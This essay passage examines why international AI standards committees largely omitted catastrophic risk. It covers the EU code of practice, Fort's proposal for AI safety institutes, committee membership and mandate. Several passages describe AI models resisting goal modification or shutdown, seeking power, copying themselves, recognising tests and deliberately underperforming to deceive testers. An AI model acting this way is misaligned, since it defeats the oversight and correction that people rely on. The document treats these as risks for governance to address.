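Meanwhile, frontier AI companies were writing rules for themselves. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* encouraged them to publish their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. Each also promised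 not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds.

These frameworks do much of what a standard does, because staff apply the same tests, thresholds and safeguards to each new model. But each company writes its own framework and can change it without anyone else's agreement, so two companies can both promise to stop at a "critical" level of biological risk and mean quite different things by it.

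METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, came closer to producing a shared text. It published a sample framework for an imaginary developer in English, French and Chinese, and released it into the public domain. METR based the sample mainly on a draft of the EU's code of practice, but also on a study of what companies' own policies had in common. It cautioned that the sample was not its ideal framework and that no one had checked it for legal compliance. Still, a small developer could download and edit it without paying for a copy or joining a national committee.

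### The code of practice

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition covers any catastrophe that such a model caused, as well as far less severe harm.

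The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. The chairs of the groups that drafted the code assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they cited estimates that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years.

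activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces the developers' duties, which include assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. Under the same article, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces, developers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. The code therefore fills a place in the law that the legislators had reserved for a standard.

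The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the work, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had warned publicly about extinction from AI, and Markus Anderljung, who had asked NIST in 2022 to restore its passage on catastrophic risk. They wrote several drafts over nine months, with comments from developers, civil society and other experts, and published the result in July 2025 without a vote by national bodies.

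Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, named four risks that every signatory must assess:

- enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons much easier to obtain
- people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- enabling large and sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
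- enabling someone to manipulate large populations or powerful decision-makers

The entry on loss of control describes almost exactly what the IEEE's AGI committee had called a failure of corrigibility. The drafters listed resistance to goal modification and power-seeking behaviour as possible causes, which Bostrom and Omohundro had predicted from theory. The concern appeared in this official European document more than eight years after the first version of Ethically Aligned Design, and no standards body had helped put it there.

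CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the code's process as a loop in which the company identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

Suppose a company is about to release a new model. It writes scenarios of how the model could contribute to a biological weapons attack, and its framework sorts the risk into tiers. In the lowest tier, the model might give a novice no more help than a search engine does. In the next, it might guide a biology graduate through steps that normally need an expert. Testers then get access to the version with the fewest safeguards and try to draw out the most dangerous performance they can. Samwald and colleagues considered at least 20 working days appropriate for most tests of this kind. If the model reaches the higher tier, the company applies the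 safeguards set for that tier and assesses the risk again before release.

Outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is no riskier than an earlier safe model or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The company must forecast when one of its models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached. It must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework and review the framework at least once a year while the model is on the market.

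The code also covers systems that recognise when they are being tested, the problem that would have defeated an ordinary shutdown trial. Testers must use techniques that reduce the risk of a model deceiving them, for example by deliberately doing badly. The code requires the best techniques available but doesn't specify which ones would work, leaving companies to keep up with the research.

Companies that sign the code still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, as they do under ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework. The code is stricter because a signatory cannot leave any of the four risks off its list and must justify its criteria to a regulator. The AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

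The code and the standardisation request also call for different evidence, although both use the term "state of the art". In its request to CEN and CENELEC, the European Commission defined the state of the art as consolidated findings that the field accepts as good practice, which need not include research still at an experimental stage. In the code, Samwald and colleagues defined it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. They also invoked the precautionary principle for systemic risks on which scientific data are poor or missing. A method for catching deceptive models that researchers published last month could be state of the art under the code, but probably not under the request.

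### Fort's proposal

In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, published a year before the code, Fort (2024) looked for a way to get this kind of expertise into international standards. By August 2024, the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada had set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced AI. Fort, then at Pivotal Research, argued that the institutes combined technical staff, official standing and international contacts, but had so far done little on standards.

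Fort was sceptical that SC 42 could manage on its own. The committee waits for its members to propose work that the market needs, takes years to finish it, and typically revises a standard only every five years. Fort thought most of the committee's members, as general standards organisations, lacked deep AI expertise and relied on domestic interests to supply it, which could let industry take over. The proposal set out three ways for the institutes to help, which could run at the same time.

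| Who would write the standards | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of the 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, all US allies or partners | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US institute and a Chinese counterpart, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
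| SC 42, with the institutes advising their national bodies | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

By these ratings, SC 42 is the wrong place to draft the standards closest to catastrophic risk. Fort thought it better suited to standards for terminology and for making systems work together, which need broad participation more than speed. The allied institutes would agree on thresholds among themselves and could then submit the finished text to SC 42, a route Cihon had also suggested in 2019. However, China and other countries might reject thresholds they had no part in setting.

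One of Fort's examples, interpretability (the study of how models reach their outputs), is doubtful. In a 2024 plan that Fort also cites, NIST listed it among the subjects that needed more basic research before standardisation. NIST considered terminology, shared testing practices and incident response ready to standardise. If NIST was right, SC 42 could not have done much with interpretability, however many institutes advised it.

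The first two options also needed governments to give the institutes larger mandates. The American institute has had a narrower mandate since June 2025, which would suit shared tests for cyber and biological capabilities better than a threshold for loss of control.

### Whether to standardise frontier AI now

In their statement, the code's chairs called it the best framework of its kind and a possible starting point for global standards. They also allowed signatories to rely on international standards wherever those cover the code's provisions, so a good standard on testing or incident reporting would have immediate users.

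A harmonised standard would give companies legal certainty, because it can provide a presumption of conformity and the code cannot. It might also benefit the public by making companies easier to compare. If every developer used the same procedure to measure how much a model helps with a cyberattack, a regulator could compare two models without first working out how their tests differed. Self-reporting makes the need for common methods more pressing. In November 2026, several civil society groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. A common reporting format would make those claims easier to verify.

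The objection that standards take too long is serious. European standards take six years on average, and the Commission wants to reduce that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). A standard requested at the end of 2026 would therefore be ready in 2032, or in 2030 if the reform worked. The chairs suggested reviewing the code about every two years, which would allow two or three revisions before 2032.

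Cihon had come to doubt that standards would much influence the leading organisations. The duties on systemic risk were written for perhaps 5 to 15 of them. These companies employ many of the people who understand the risks best, so a standards committee on the subject would depend heavily on the firms it was writing for. The code also depended on them, but its independent chairs could overrule a company without needing consensus.

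A weak standard might be worse than none. Once a harmonised standard on systemic risk exists, the Act no longer provides for developers to rely on the code, and following the standard gives a company stronger legal protection than following the code did. If JTC 21 wrote such a standard using the Commission's definition of the state of the art from the 2025 request, it might omit tests for deception because the research was still experimental. A developer could then drop those tests and be in a safer legal position than before. The Commission could avoid this by setting a stricter definition in its request, or by refusing to list the standard in the Official Journal.

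These objections are strongest for thresholds and safeguards, where the science is least settled. They are weaker for terminology, incident reports and test documentation, which could stay useful even if the tests changed. Standardising those first would also produce some of the evidence a later committee would want before setting a threshold.

### The position in late 2026

The European standards are late even for ordinary high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays in September 2024, and in April 2025 they expected to finish the work in 2026, according to *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025). The Commission's new request in June 2025 nevertheless gave them only about ten weeks, until 31 August, and they missed that deadline too. In October they announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, in *Update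 on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025). One measure was to have a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 finish six of the most delayed drafts.

The EU then postponed part of the law through an amending regulation of July 2026, reported in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the regulation moved the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, partly so that companies would have the standards first. CEN and CENELEC published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, while the others were still in development. The next month, the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions, called for more openness about how these standards are made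 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

JTC 21 has not received a request for standards on systemic risk. The European Parliament timeline shows that by October 2026 the Commission had requested no standards on general-purpose models and was directing developers to the code instead. SC 42 has come closer to addressing systemic risk with the two documents that James Gealy edits, one on testing language models and one on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, but the second is still a preliminary item.

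The duties on frontier developers took effect in August 2025, before a standard was in place, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. By November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and how they had changed their practices since. Uuk reports that it also asked about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions concern loss of control in systems already in use, and the Commission's most detailed reference for them is a code of practice.

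TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, warned in its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 that future AI systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from people. A second edition, published a year later, added a warning about knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Both editions are guidance, not technical standards, so no company can certify itself against them.

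## Do mandate and standards of evidence explain the gap?

By late 2026, the most detailed official texts on catastrophic AI risk had come from governments and the experts they appointed, as the mandate explanation predicts. Standards bodies help companies trade, make compatible products and run their organisations, and on this view protecting a whole society from disaster is a job for governments.

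### Why a standards body might leave catastrophe to governments

ISO had examined the limits of its own authority long before it created SC 42. In 2002 its Technical Management Board set up an advisory group to decide whether ISO should write anything about the social responsibility of companies. In April 2004 the group advised ISO to go ahead only if it met seven conditions. One was that ISO recognise it lacked "the authority or legitimacy" to set social obligations that governments and intergovernmental organisations properly define. Another was that it narrow the subject to avoid issues "that can only be resolved through political processes".

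How much risk of a global disaster to accept is surely one of those issues. Suppose the members of SC 42 had voted to let developers release a model with up to a one in 10,000 chance of causing mass deaths. People everywhere would bear the risk, most would never hear of the vote, and some of the national bodies that vote are private associations. Voters can at least remove a government that makes such a decision badly.

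There is also a practical argument for keeping some tests out of published standards. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons requires knowing which details are dangerous, and it would be unwise to list them in a document that anyone can buy. Governments can keep such tests secret.

### What ISO did about social responsibility

ISO broadly accepted the group's recommendations in June 2004, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen's *ISO to go ahead with guidelines for social responsibility*, and asked its members to vote that autumn. ISO's *New work item proposal* (2004) describes a guidance-only standard for organisations of every kind. Drafters would use "should" throughout, nobody would certify companies against the standard, and it was not meant to reduce governments' authority.

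Because the field was new to it, ISO also changed how it worked. Each country could send up to six experts, one each from industry, government, labour, consumer groups, non-governmental organisations and a category for everyone else. ISO had hoped to finish in three years but published the standard, ISO 26000, in November 2010, nearly six years after the vote closed. According to RELX's *Guidance on Social Responsibility*, the standard recommends that businesses take a precautionary approach to protecting the environment, which generally means acting before proof of harm is complete. The legal paper *ISO 26000* treats the standard as an emerging global custom that governments and courts could apply to multinational companies.

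So ISO can publish advice on what organisations owe to society if it leaves political decisions to others. A guide on how frontier developers should look for catastrophic risks, whom they should consult and when they should warn a government would have met most of the advisory group's conditions, but a limit on the acceptable probability of disaster would not have. ISO's mandate therefore better explains why ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum acceptable harm than why it does not address catastrophe.

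A defender of the explanation could reply that ISO 26000 rested on agreements governments had already made. The 2004 proposal lists dozens of treaties, declarations and codes, from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to the Montreal Protocol. SC 42 had no comparable intergovernmental text on catastrophic AI risk until the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, when most of the committee's general documents were already finished. The lack of such a text helps explain why the committee didn't address catastrophic risk before 2023, but it is a weaker explanation for the committee's silence since then.

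ISO may also have found the experience discouraging. When Sweden's standards body later proposed a permanent committee on social responsibility, business groups and others opposed it. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Joint letter from 8 organizations*, groups including the Center for International Environmental Law and Investors Against Genocide rejected audit-based human rights standards as "reductive". People worried about AI catastrophe could have objected to a certificate for safe frontier AI on the same grounds.

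### Rare disasters and IEC 61508

Standards bodies do cover some severe hazards. The IEC began publishing IEC 61508, a standard on functional safety, in 1998, and engineers use it for equipment whose failure could kill many people.

Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor would rise dangerously about once every ten years, and an explosion could destroy part of the nearby town. The company and its regulator decide to tolerate one explosion in 20,000 years. The automatic shutdown system can then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, since (1/20,000) ÷ (1/10) = 1/2,000. This falls in the third of the four safety levels in IEC 61508, which covers systems that fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 times. The engineers follow that level's requirements for design, testing and maintenance.

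Regulators, companies and the public, not the IEC, have to settle the figure of 20,000 years, and the standard gives engineers a way to meet whatever target they choose. SC 42 could have divided the work the same way, with governments deciding how much risk of an AI disaster is tolerable and the committee specifying how a developer shows that it has met the target.

International safety standards also cover disasters larger than an industrial explosion that threatens one town. Cihon points out that international bodies have written them for nuclear energy, where one accident can contaminate several countries. Governments need technical standards to license and inspect nuclear plants.

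### Rules, custom and money

The 2017 ISO/IEC rules, in force when JTC 1 founded SC 42, did not bar work on catastrophic AI risk. They allowed a participating country to appeal against a committee's "action, or inaction" if it harmed trade "or such public factors as safety, health or environment". A country that thought SC 42 was neglecting a danger to the public therefore had grounds to appeal, but there is no sign that any country did.

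Custom is a more likely explanation. ISO/IEC suggest that anyone proposing a new field of work list the countries for which the subject is important to "their national commercial interests". In its business plan for 2025, JTC 1 (2026) describes its more than 3,600 standards mainly by how they have met market needs, though it also counts contributions to 14 of the United Nations' 17 development goals. Someone who spends years in such an organisation will probably come to believe that a good proposal is one companies are asking for.

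Financial incentives reinforce the habit. ISO and IEC won't start new work without "a clear indication" that enough interested parties will supply people and funds, and they suggest that a proposal estimate how many copies the standard might sell. A bank has a reason to send an expert to work on a data quality standard because the standard can save it money. No single company has a comparable reason to work on a standard that prevents a global disaster. Cihon made a similar argument about safety research in 2019.

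However, the rules don't require industry to pay for the experts. A charity or a government could have done so, and the sums were small by the standards of AI research. The limit therefore seems to come much more from custom and cost than from the rules. Anyone with a modest budget and the support of enough national bodies could have tried to get past it, so it is too weak a barrier to support the mandate explanation.

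### No test and no incident

Standards of evidence could explain the gap because committees write down practices that already work so that everyone can follow them, and AI in 2018 was among the least stable technologies. On its 2004 form for new proposals, ISO asked "Is the technology reasonably stabilized?" and how soon advances might make the standard outdated.

Standards committees also had no established practice to codify, since corrigibility was still an unsolved research problem. Nobody had lost control of an advanced AI system in a way that investigators could study. A committee that wrote a requirement anyway would have had to invent the test, and if the test was bad, developers might have used its certificates to claim that dangerous systems were safe.

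This problem applies to IEC 61508 more than the argument about mandate does. Engineers can use records of how often parts fail to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If each of two independent valves fails to close once in 50 times, both will fail together about once in 2,500 times. In 2018 no one could make this calculation for loss of control, because no one could give a rate for events such as "the system notices that it is under test" or "the system copies itself to another computer".

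Ethics guidelines, which are not put to a ballot and set no technical requirements, follow a similar pattern. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 major guidelines and found privacy and fairness in 18 of them and accountability in 17. Engineers had also developed tools for these subjects, or could, because they are relatively easy to express in mathematics. If even guideline writers preferred problems with technical solutions, a committee of engineers would probably prefer them more strongly.

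### What AI researchers believed

Few researchers at the time thought catastrophic risk was urgent, though it was not a fringe idea among them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 researchers emailed in May and June 2016, 352 replied.

The median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines outperforming people at every task would have an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" effect on humanity in the long run. The median for a bad but less extreme outcome was 10%. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising AI's risks, and 12% wanted less.

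Some respondents also read an excerpt in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a highly capable system with a badly chosen objective could do great harm. Seventy percent thought this problem was at least moderately important, and 11% said it was not real. But 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, while about 8% thought it was more valuable.

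These answers fit what several standards groups did. The P7001 drafters left AGI for a later revision, and the IEEE listed it as a future concern and called it "Alleged". A drafter who shared the majority view could accept that the danger was real and still see no reason to devote a meeting to it.

The forecasts give less support for waiting than they seem to. On average, respondents expected a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but also a 10% chance that this would happen within nine years, by 2025. SC 42 published its vocabulary, including a definition of AGI, in 2022, and on the usual five-year cycle its first review was not due until 2027, two years after that date.

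A safety engineer who believed the 5% figure would consider it enormous. But the figure is a matter of opinion, and IEC 61508 has no method for combining it with the failure rate of a valve. The respondents were also less experienced and less cited on average than a sample of those who didn't reply. Grace and colleagues found that neither seniority nor citations predicted when people expected such machines, though those who replied may still have differed from the rest in their views on other questions. The survey covered machine learning researchers, not the engineers and standards managers on the committees, who may have been more sceptical.

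### A danger that the reviewers overlooked

Hagendorff also reported that none of the 22 guidelines discusses AGI. At least three do: Version 1 of Ethically Aligned Design, the Asilomar principles (which include a passage on existential risk), and OpenAI's charter (which is entirely about AGI). Hagendorff is right that the subject was rare, but citing the paper as evidence that it was completely absent repeats the error.

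Hagendorff sorted the guidelines by 22 kinds of ethical issue, from privacy to the protection of whistleblowers, but had no category for AGI or existential risk. The table marks 14 subjects for Version 1 but does not reflect an entire chapter.

In a preprint, Hagendorff (2019) called the absence of existential threats "the most striking aspect" of what the guidelines lacked. In the published paper, Hagendorff instead wrote that the omission "can be justified" because AGI and machine consciousness are "purely speculative". Hagendorff still thought that guidelines could address AGI by discussing whether to prohibit certain kinds of research, since a significant part of the AI community considered the danger likely.

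Hagendorff suggested that the topic was absent because most guidelines came from computer scientists, not from philosophers or others who work on speculative questions. In this account, people without technical experience were more likely to fear superintelligence, while "real" experts found the idea of strong AI "rather absurd". The 2016 survey doesn't support this. Only 11% of the machine learning researchers who answered said Russell's problem was not real. Computer scientists had also helped write the IEEE's chapter.

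The suggestion reflects a real division between people who worked on AI ethics and those who worked on AI safety. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote that there was concern about superintelligence "in some quarters", while others ignored the issue or considered it science fiction. The two groups differed on what made a risk serious. Hagendorff listed political abuse of AI and the technology's hidden social and environmental costs among the subjects that guidelines neglected "without any good reason". These harms were already affecting people. Safety researchers gave more weight to how much humanity could lose, even if the chance was small and nobody had yet been hurt.

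This affected standards because the ethics side supplied most of the ready-made lists of themes. SC 42 took the themes of its report on ethical and societal concerns mainly from a study of AI principles much like those Hagendorff reviewed. A drafter who started from the most common themes in such documents would have often found bias and transparency but rarely catastrophe.

Citing a paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Cihon argued that near-term and long-term AI policy should not be separate. Cihon thought a standard on explainability or security could also reduce long-term risks if it moved funding away from opaque and unsafe methods. This is plausible, and it gave people concerned with near-term risks and those concerned with long-term risks a reason to write standards together. It also meant a committee could do useful work for both groups without mentioning catastrophic risk.

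Lack of evidence can't be the only reason for what the guidelines left out, because most of them also omitted well-documented harms. Only two of the 22 discuss hidden harms such as energy use and the labour of people who label training data, though researchers measured both.

### Nanotechnology and bias

ISO also set up a committee on nanotechnologies, TC 229, in 2005, before anyone knew how dangerous they were. Toxicologists suspected that some very small particles could damage the lungs, but they had little data and few agreed ways to measure exposure. One of TC 229's first working groups covered health, safety and the environment, and in 2008 the committee published a technical report on protecting workers.

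In 2014 it went further and published a technical specification for workplaces where little or nothing is known about a material's toxicity. Suppose a paint factory starts using a new powder. The company assigns the powder to a hazard band, using whatever it knows about similar materials, and assigns the work to an exposure band, since pouring dry powder releases more dust than stirring a paste. The two bands determine the precautions, from ordinary ventilation to a sealed enclosure. If important information is missing, the company has to assume a worse band.

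A committee could have applied the same logic to AI in 2018, with developers treating an untested system as more dangerous than a tested one and isolating it until they knew more. Frontier companies later wrote something similar into their own frameworks, so a committee did not need a settled test of loss of control before adopting the idea.

TC 229 had an advantage, however, because doctors already knew what asbestos and fine dust do to the lungs, and toxicologists could expose animals to new particles and look for the same damage. The nanotechnology hazard most like runaway AI was "grey goo", the idea that self-copying machines might consume the natural world. None of the committee's working groups was devoted to it. The comparison suggests that a committee will accept great uncertainty about the size of a hazard if people have seen something like it before.

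SC 42's work on bias supports the same conclusion. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) examined over 500 AI standards and found that concepts such as fairness are persistently hard to turn into technical requirements. For example, suppose 50 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 20 of 100 in another. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would make no mistakes about either group, but it would approve 50% of one and 20% of the other. People would disagree about whether this is fair, because the error rates are equal but the approval rates are not.

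SC 42 published a technical report on bias in 2021 without settling such disputes. Schiff cites it as an example of a document that introduces expectations about how a system should perform but tends to stop short of exact thresholds. A report on loss of control could have taken the same form, listing the competing definitions of corrigibility, describing the methods researchers had tried, and explaining why none fully worked.

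But people who disagreed about how to measure bias rarely doubted that it existed. Journalists and researchers had found it in systems that courts and employers were using. In 2018, many engineers doubted that any system would ever be able to resist its operators, and they might have seen a survey of methods for controlling one as a survey of solutions to an imaginary problem. Committees wanted at least one real example of the hazard or of something similar, but they didn't insist on an agreed test. The explanation is much stronger with this adjustment.

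### Cases that tell the two apart

The European standards request of June 2025 best supports the explanation that mandate caused the gap. The evidence on misuse had improved by then, but the request still covered only high-risk systems, and no European standard on systemic risk followed.

NIST's 2024 profile on generative AI covers weapons and cyberattacks but not loss of control. NIST's mandate remained broad while the evidence varied from one danger to the next, so this omission favours standards of evidence over mandate as the explanation. Ethically Aligned Design supports the same explanation, because it hedges about AGI even though the IEEE's volunteers could write about whatever they considered important.

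SC 42's scope has not changed since 2017, so its mandate can't explain why the committee has begun work on incident reporting and on attacking language models to find their weaknesses. New evidence could explain it, because such models now exist and have failed in public, but so could the arrival of new committee members in the same years.

Many of the other cases fit both explanations, including the absence of catastrophe from ISO/IEC 42001. The P7001 group left out AGI because it was too far off, which could mean the group saw no present need for a standard or had nothing solid to write about. The 2024 controllability specification covers handovers that engineers can test and companies can use, so it fits both explanations too.

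Neither mandate nor standards of evidence easily explains the gap in SC 42's 2022 report on ethical and societal concerns. ISO's board had allowed the committee to work on at least some societal concerns, and the drafters included hypothetical cases about a trolley and a hospital, so they did not limit themselves to tested hazards.

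## Does it matter who took part?

SC 42's 2022 report on ethical and societal concerns may lack a passage on catastrophe simply because nobody who worked on it asked for one. A list of the drafters and their employers would help to test this, but SC 42 doesn't publish one. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, found so little public data on who proposes and drafts standards that they interviewed 50 people who write standards, use them or compete with them. Outsiders have to rely on membership totals, lists of liaison organisations and people's own accounts of their work.

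### How SC 42 grew

In September 2020 ISO/IEC JTC 1 counted 31 voting countries and 16 observers in SC 42. Five years later it counted 49 voting countries and 26 observers. Attendance at SC 42's general meetings rose from about 150 in person before the pandemic to about 250, half of them online. By then the committee had more than 800 experts and over 85 liaisons, most of them with other ISO and IEC committees and only 26 with outside organisations.

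ISO's own list of outside liaisons is slightly longer, with 28 entries. It includes bodies for trade unions, consumers, small businesses, makers of medical devices, and film and television engineers. None is devoted to catastrophic risk. The closest are probably the Partnership on AI and MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes benchmarks for AI. An IEC subcommittee on control systems for nuclear plants can also read SC 42's documents. Its members presumably know a lot about preventing disasters, but not about software that resists its operators.

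The list shows that no organisation dedicated to catastrophic risk took part, but an individual worried about it could still have joined through a national body, as Nicolas Moës of The Future Society did for Belgium.

### Who the experts work for

The most detailed attempt to identify the people on an AI standards committee is *Bias baked in* (2025) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. As well as the Huawei executive who chaired SC 42, the report identifies employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA who led working groups. People active in both SC 42 and JTC 21, the European committee, told the group that large technology companies dominated SC 42 even more than JTC 21. But the report has no count of SC 42's experts, and the latest figures the group could find for ISO as a whole came from a 2004 study.

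To identify members of JTC 21, the researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others whom colleagues or conference organisers had described as members. They found 143 people. They also looked at three national committees that publish their membership. These committees matter for SC 42 too, because each country votes there through its national body.

| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academics | Civil society |
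|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | Not given | More than half | 18%, including researchers | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people | Not given | Fewer organisations than Philips had branches |
| ISO committees in 2004 | Not given | About half, including consultants | Under 10% | 3% |

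The JTC 21 count depends on people advertising their membership. Consultants have more reason to do that than civil servants, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias. The count also missed many members, since the European Commission put the total at more than 200. It found 78 experts from companies and consultancies. If the committee had exactly 200 experts, the count missed 57, and industry's share was between 39% (if none of the 57 worked in industry) and 68% (if all of them did).

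In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The finding came from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent to members in March 2025. The Commission didn't give a response rate, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. A year before its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

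Both counts could be right. Of the 143 people on LinkedIn, 54 (38%) were employees of corporations and another 24 worked for consultancies. If the questionnaire counted many consultants as independents, the two counts could show different majorities even for the same group of people. Consultants are also the hardest people to classify, because they do not have to reveal whose interests they are paid to represent.

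A better count would be difficult because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, cleared the Commission of maladministration but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

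None of these sources covers the experts' views on catastrophic risk, and an expert's employer is a poor guide to them. An IBM engineer may worry about losing control of AI, while a consumer advocate may consider the idea absurd. The figures show who paid the experts, which is at best a rough guide to what the committee was likely to discuss.

### What it costs to take part

SC 42 held its first four general meetings in Beijing, California, Dublin and Tokyo within 18 months. Suppose a non-profit sends one researcher to two meetings a year for three years, at $3,000 a trip, and the researcher also spends a day a week on drafts and calls. The travel costs $18,000. If the researcher earns $100,000 a year, the time costs another $60,000. Remote meetings have since made it possible to avoid the travel costs, but not the cost of the researcher's time.

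New participants also need time to learn the procedures. One member of a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents, while some colleagues had been working on standards for 20 years. *Harmonising Artificial Intelligence* (McFadden, Jones and colleagues, 2021) recommended training for people who aren't AI experts, and more cooperation between civil society groups so that they could share the work. The paper was a desk study, but one author had spent thirty years in standards organisations.

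*Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023) reports similar complaints from experts and civil society groups, most of whom mentioned the time involved, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry. Galvagna could interview only a few people, partly because the names of JTC 21's experts are not public. At her workshop for civil society groups, few participants felt they knew enough about AI and European standards to contribute much.

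The European Union funds some groups to help them overcome these barriers. EU law guarantees access to the European standards process for organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, though they have no vote. The European Commission gives the trade union confederation an average of €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, and the environmental coalition €833,000.

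The unions, with less than half the money, lead JTC 21's group on inclusiveness and take part in its technical discussions. The environmental coalition mostly just follows the work. Small Business Standards, which receives €1.65 million, leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management. Funded outside organisations can therefore get senior positions, but funding is not enough if they have more pressing concerns elsewhere.

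Groups concerned with catastrophic AI risk have no such place. They could have paid to take part themselves, since the sums are modest, but they would have had to decide that a committee seat was worth more than hiring another researcher.

### How the membership could have shaped the agenda

A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make much the same point in a meeting, then realising that they all had the same line manager. If all 49 of SC 42's voting countries, and no others, voted on an enquiry draft, 13 noes would stop it. A company with influence in seven delegations could therefore have more than half the noes it needed, although each delegation is supposed to follow the position its national committee has agreed.

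The power to block a standard matters only if someone proposes one, and there is no sign that anyone proposed a standard on catastrophic risk. Influence over first drafts may matter more. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for years, said that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, so companies that already have an internal policy "can set the frame". An officer of one national AI committee estimated that about 20 members follow the work and at most five write the standards.

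This makes the absence of the frontier laboratories seem important. A laboratory with a policy on dangerous capabilities could have offered it as a first draft, and two or three determined employees might have been enough to see it through to publication. Corporate Europe Observatory found Google, Microsoft and Amazon on JTC 21, and Google and Meta on the British committee, but did not name OpenAI or Anthropic among the participants. However, the laboratories had no such policies to offer until about 2023, when SC 42 had already finished most of its general documents. Google did take part, and the standards still largely left out catastrophic risk.

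The laboratories might also have argued for weaker text. An expert on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that requirements cost industry a lot of money, and that lobbying by technology companies often limited ISO/IEC documents to recommendations. That would help explain why SC 42's risk guidance sets no requirements, but not why it contains no advice on catastrophe, since companies could have ignored such advice at no cost.

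Regional imbalance is an even weaker explanation. Just over a third of the national bodies in SC 42 are from developing countries, so richer countries are heavily over-represented. But the groups that campaigned on catastrophic risk were mostly in the United States and Britain, so this imbalance should have favoured them.

The dispute over the definition of risk shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of membership. The definition lets a company weigh harm to others against its own objectives. The same expert said nobody had challenged it at SC 42 until JTC 21 had to write standards for a law that protects health, safety and fundamental rights. Many experts sit on both committees, so some who had accepted the definition at SC 42 had reason to question it at JTC 21. This suggests that the committee's mandate mattered more than who took part. But JTC 21 also had more members from civil society,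 so the law was not the only difference between the committees.

### When advocates did take part

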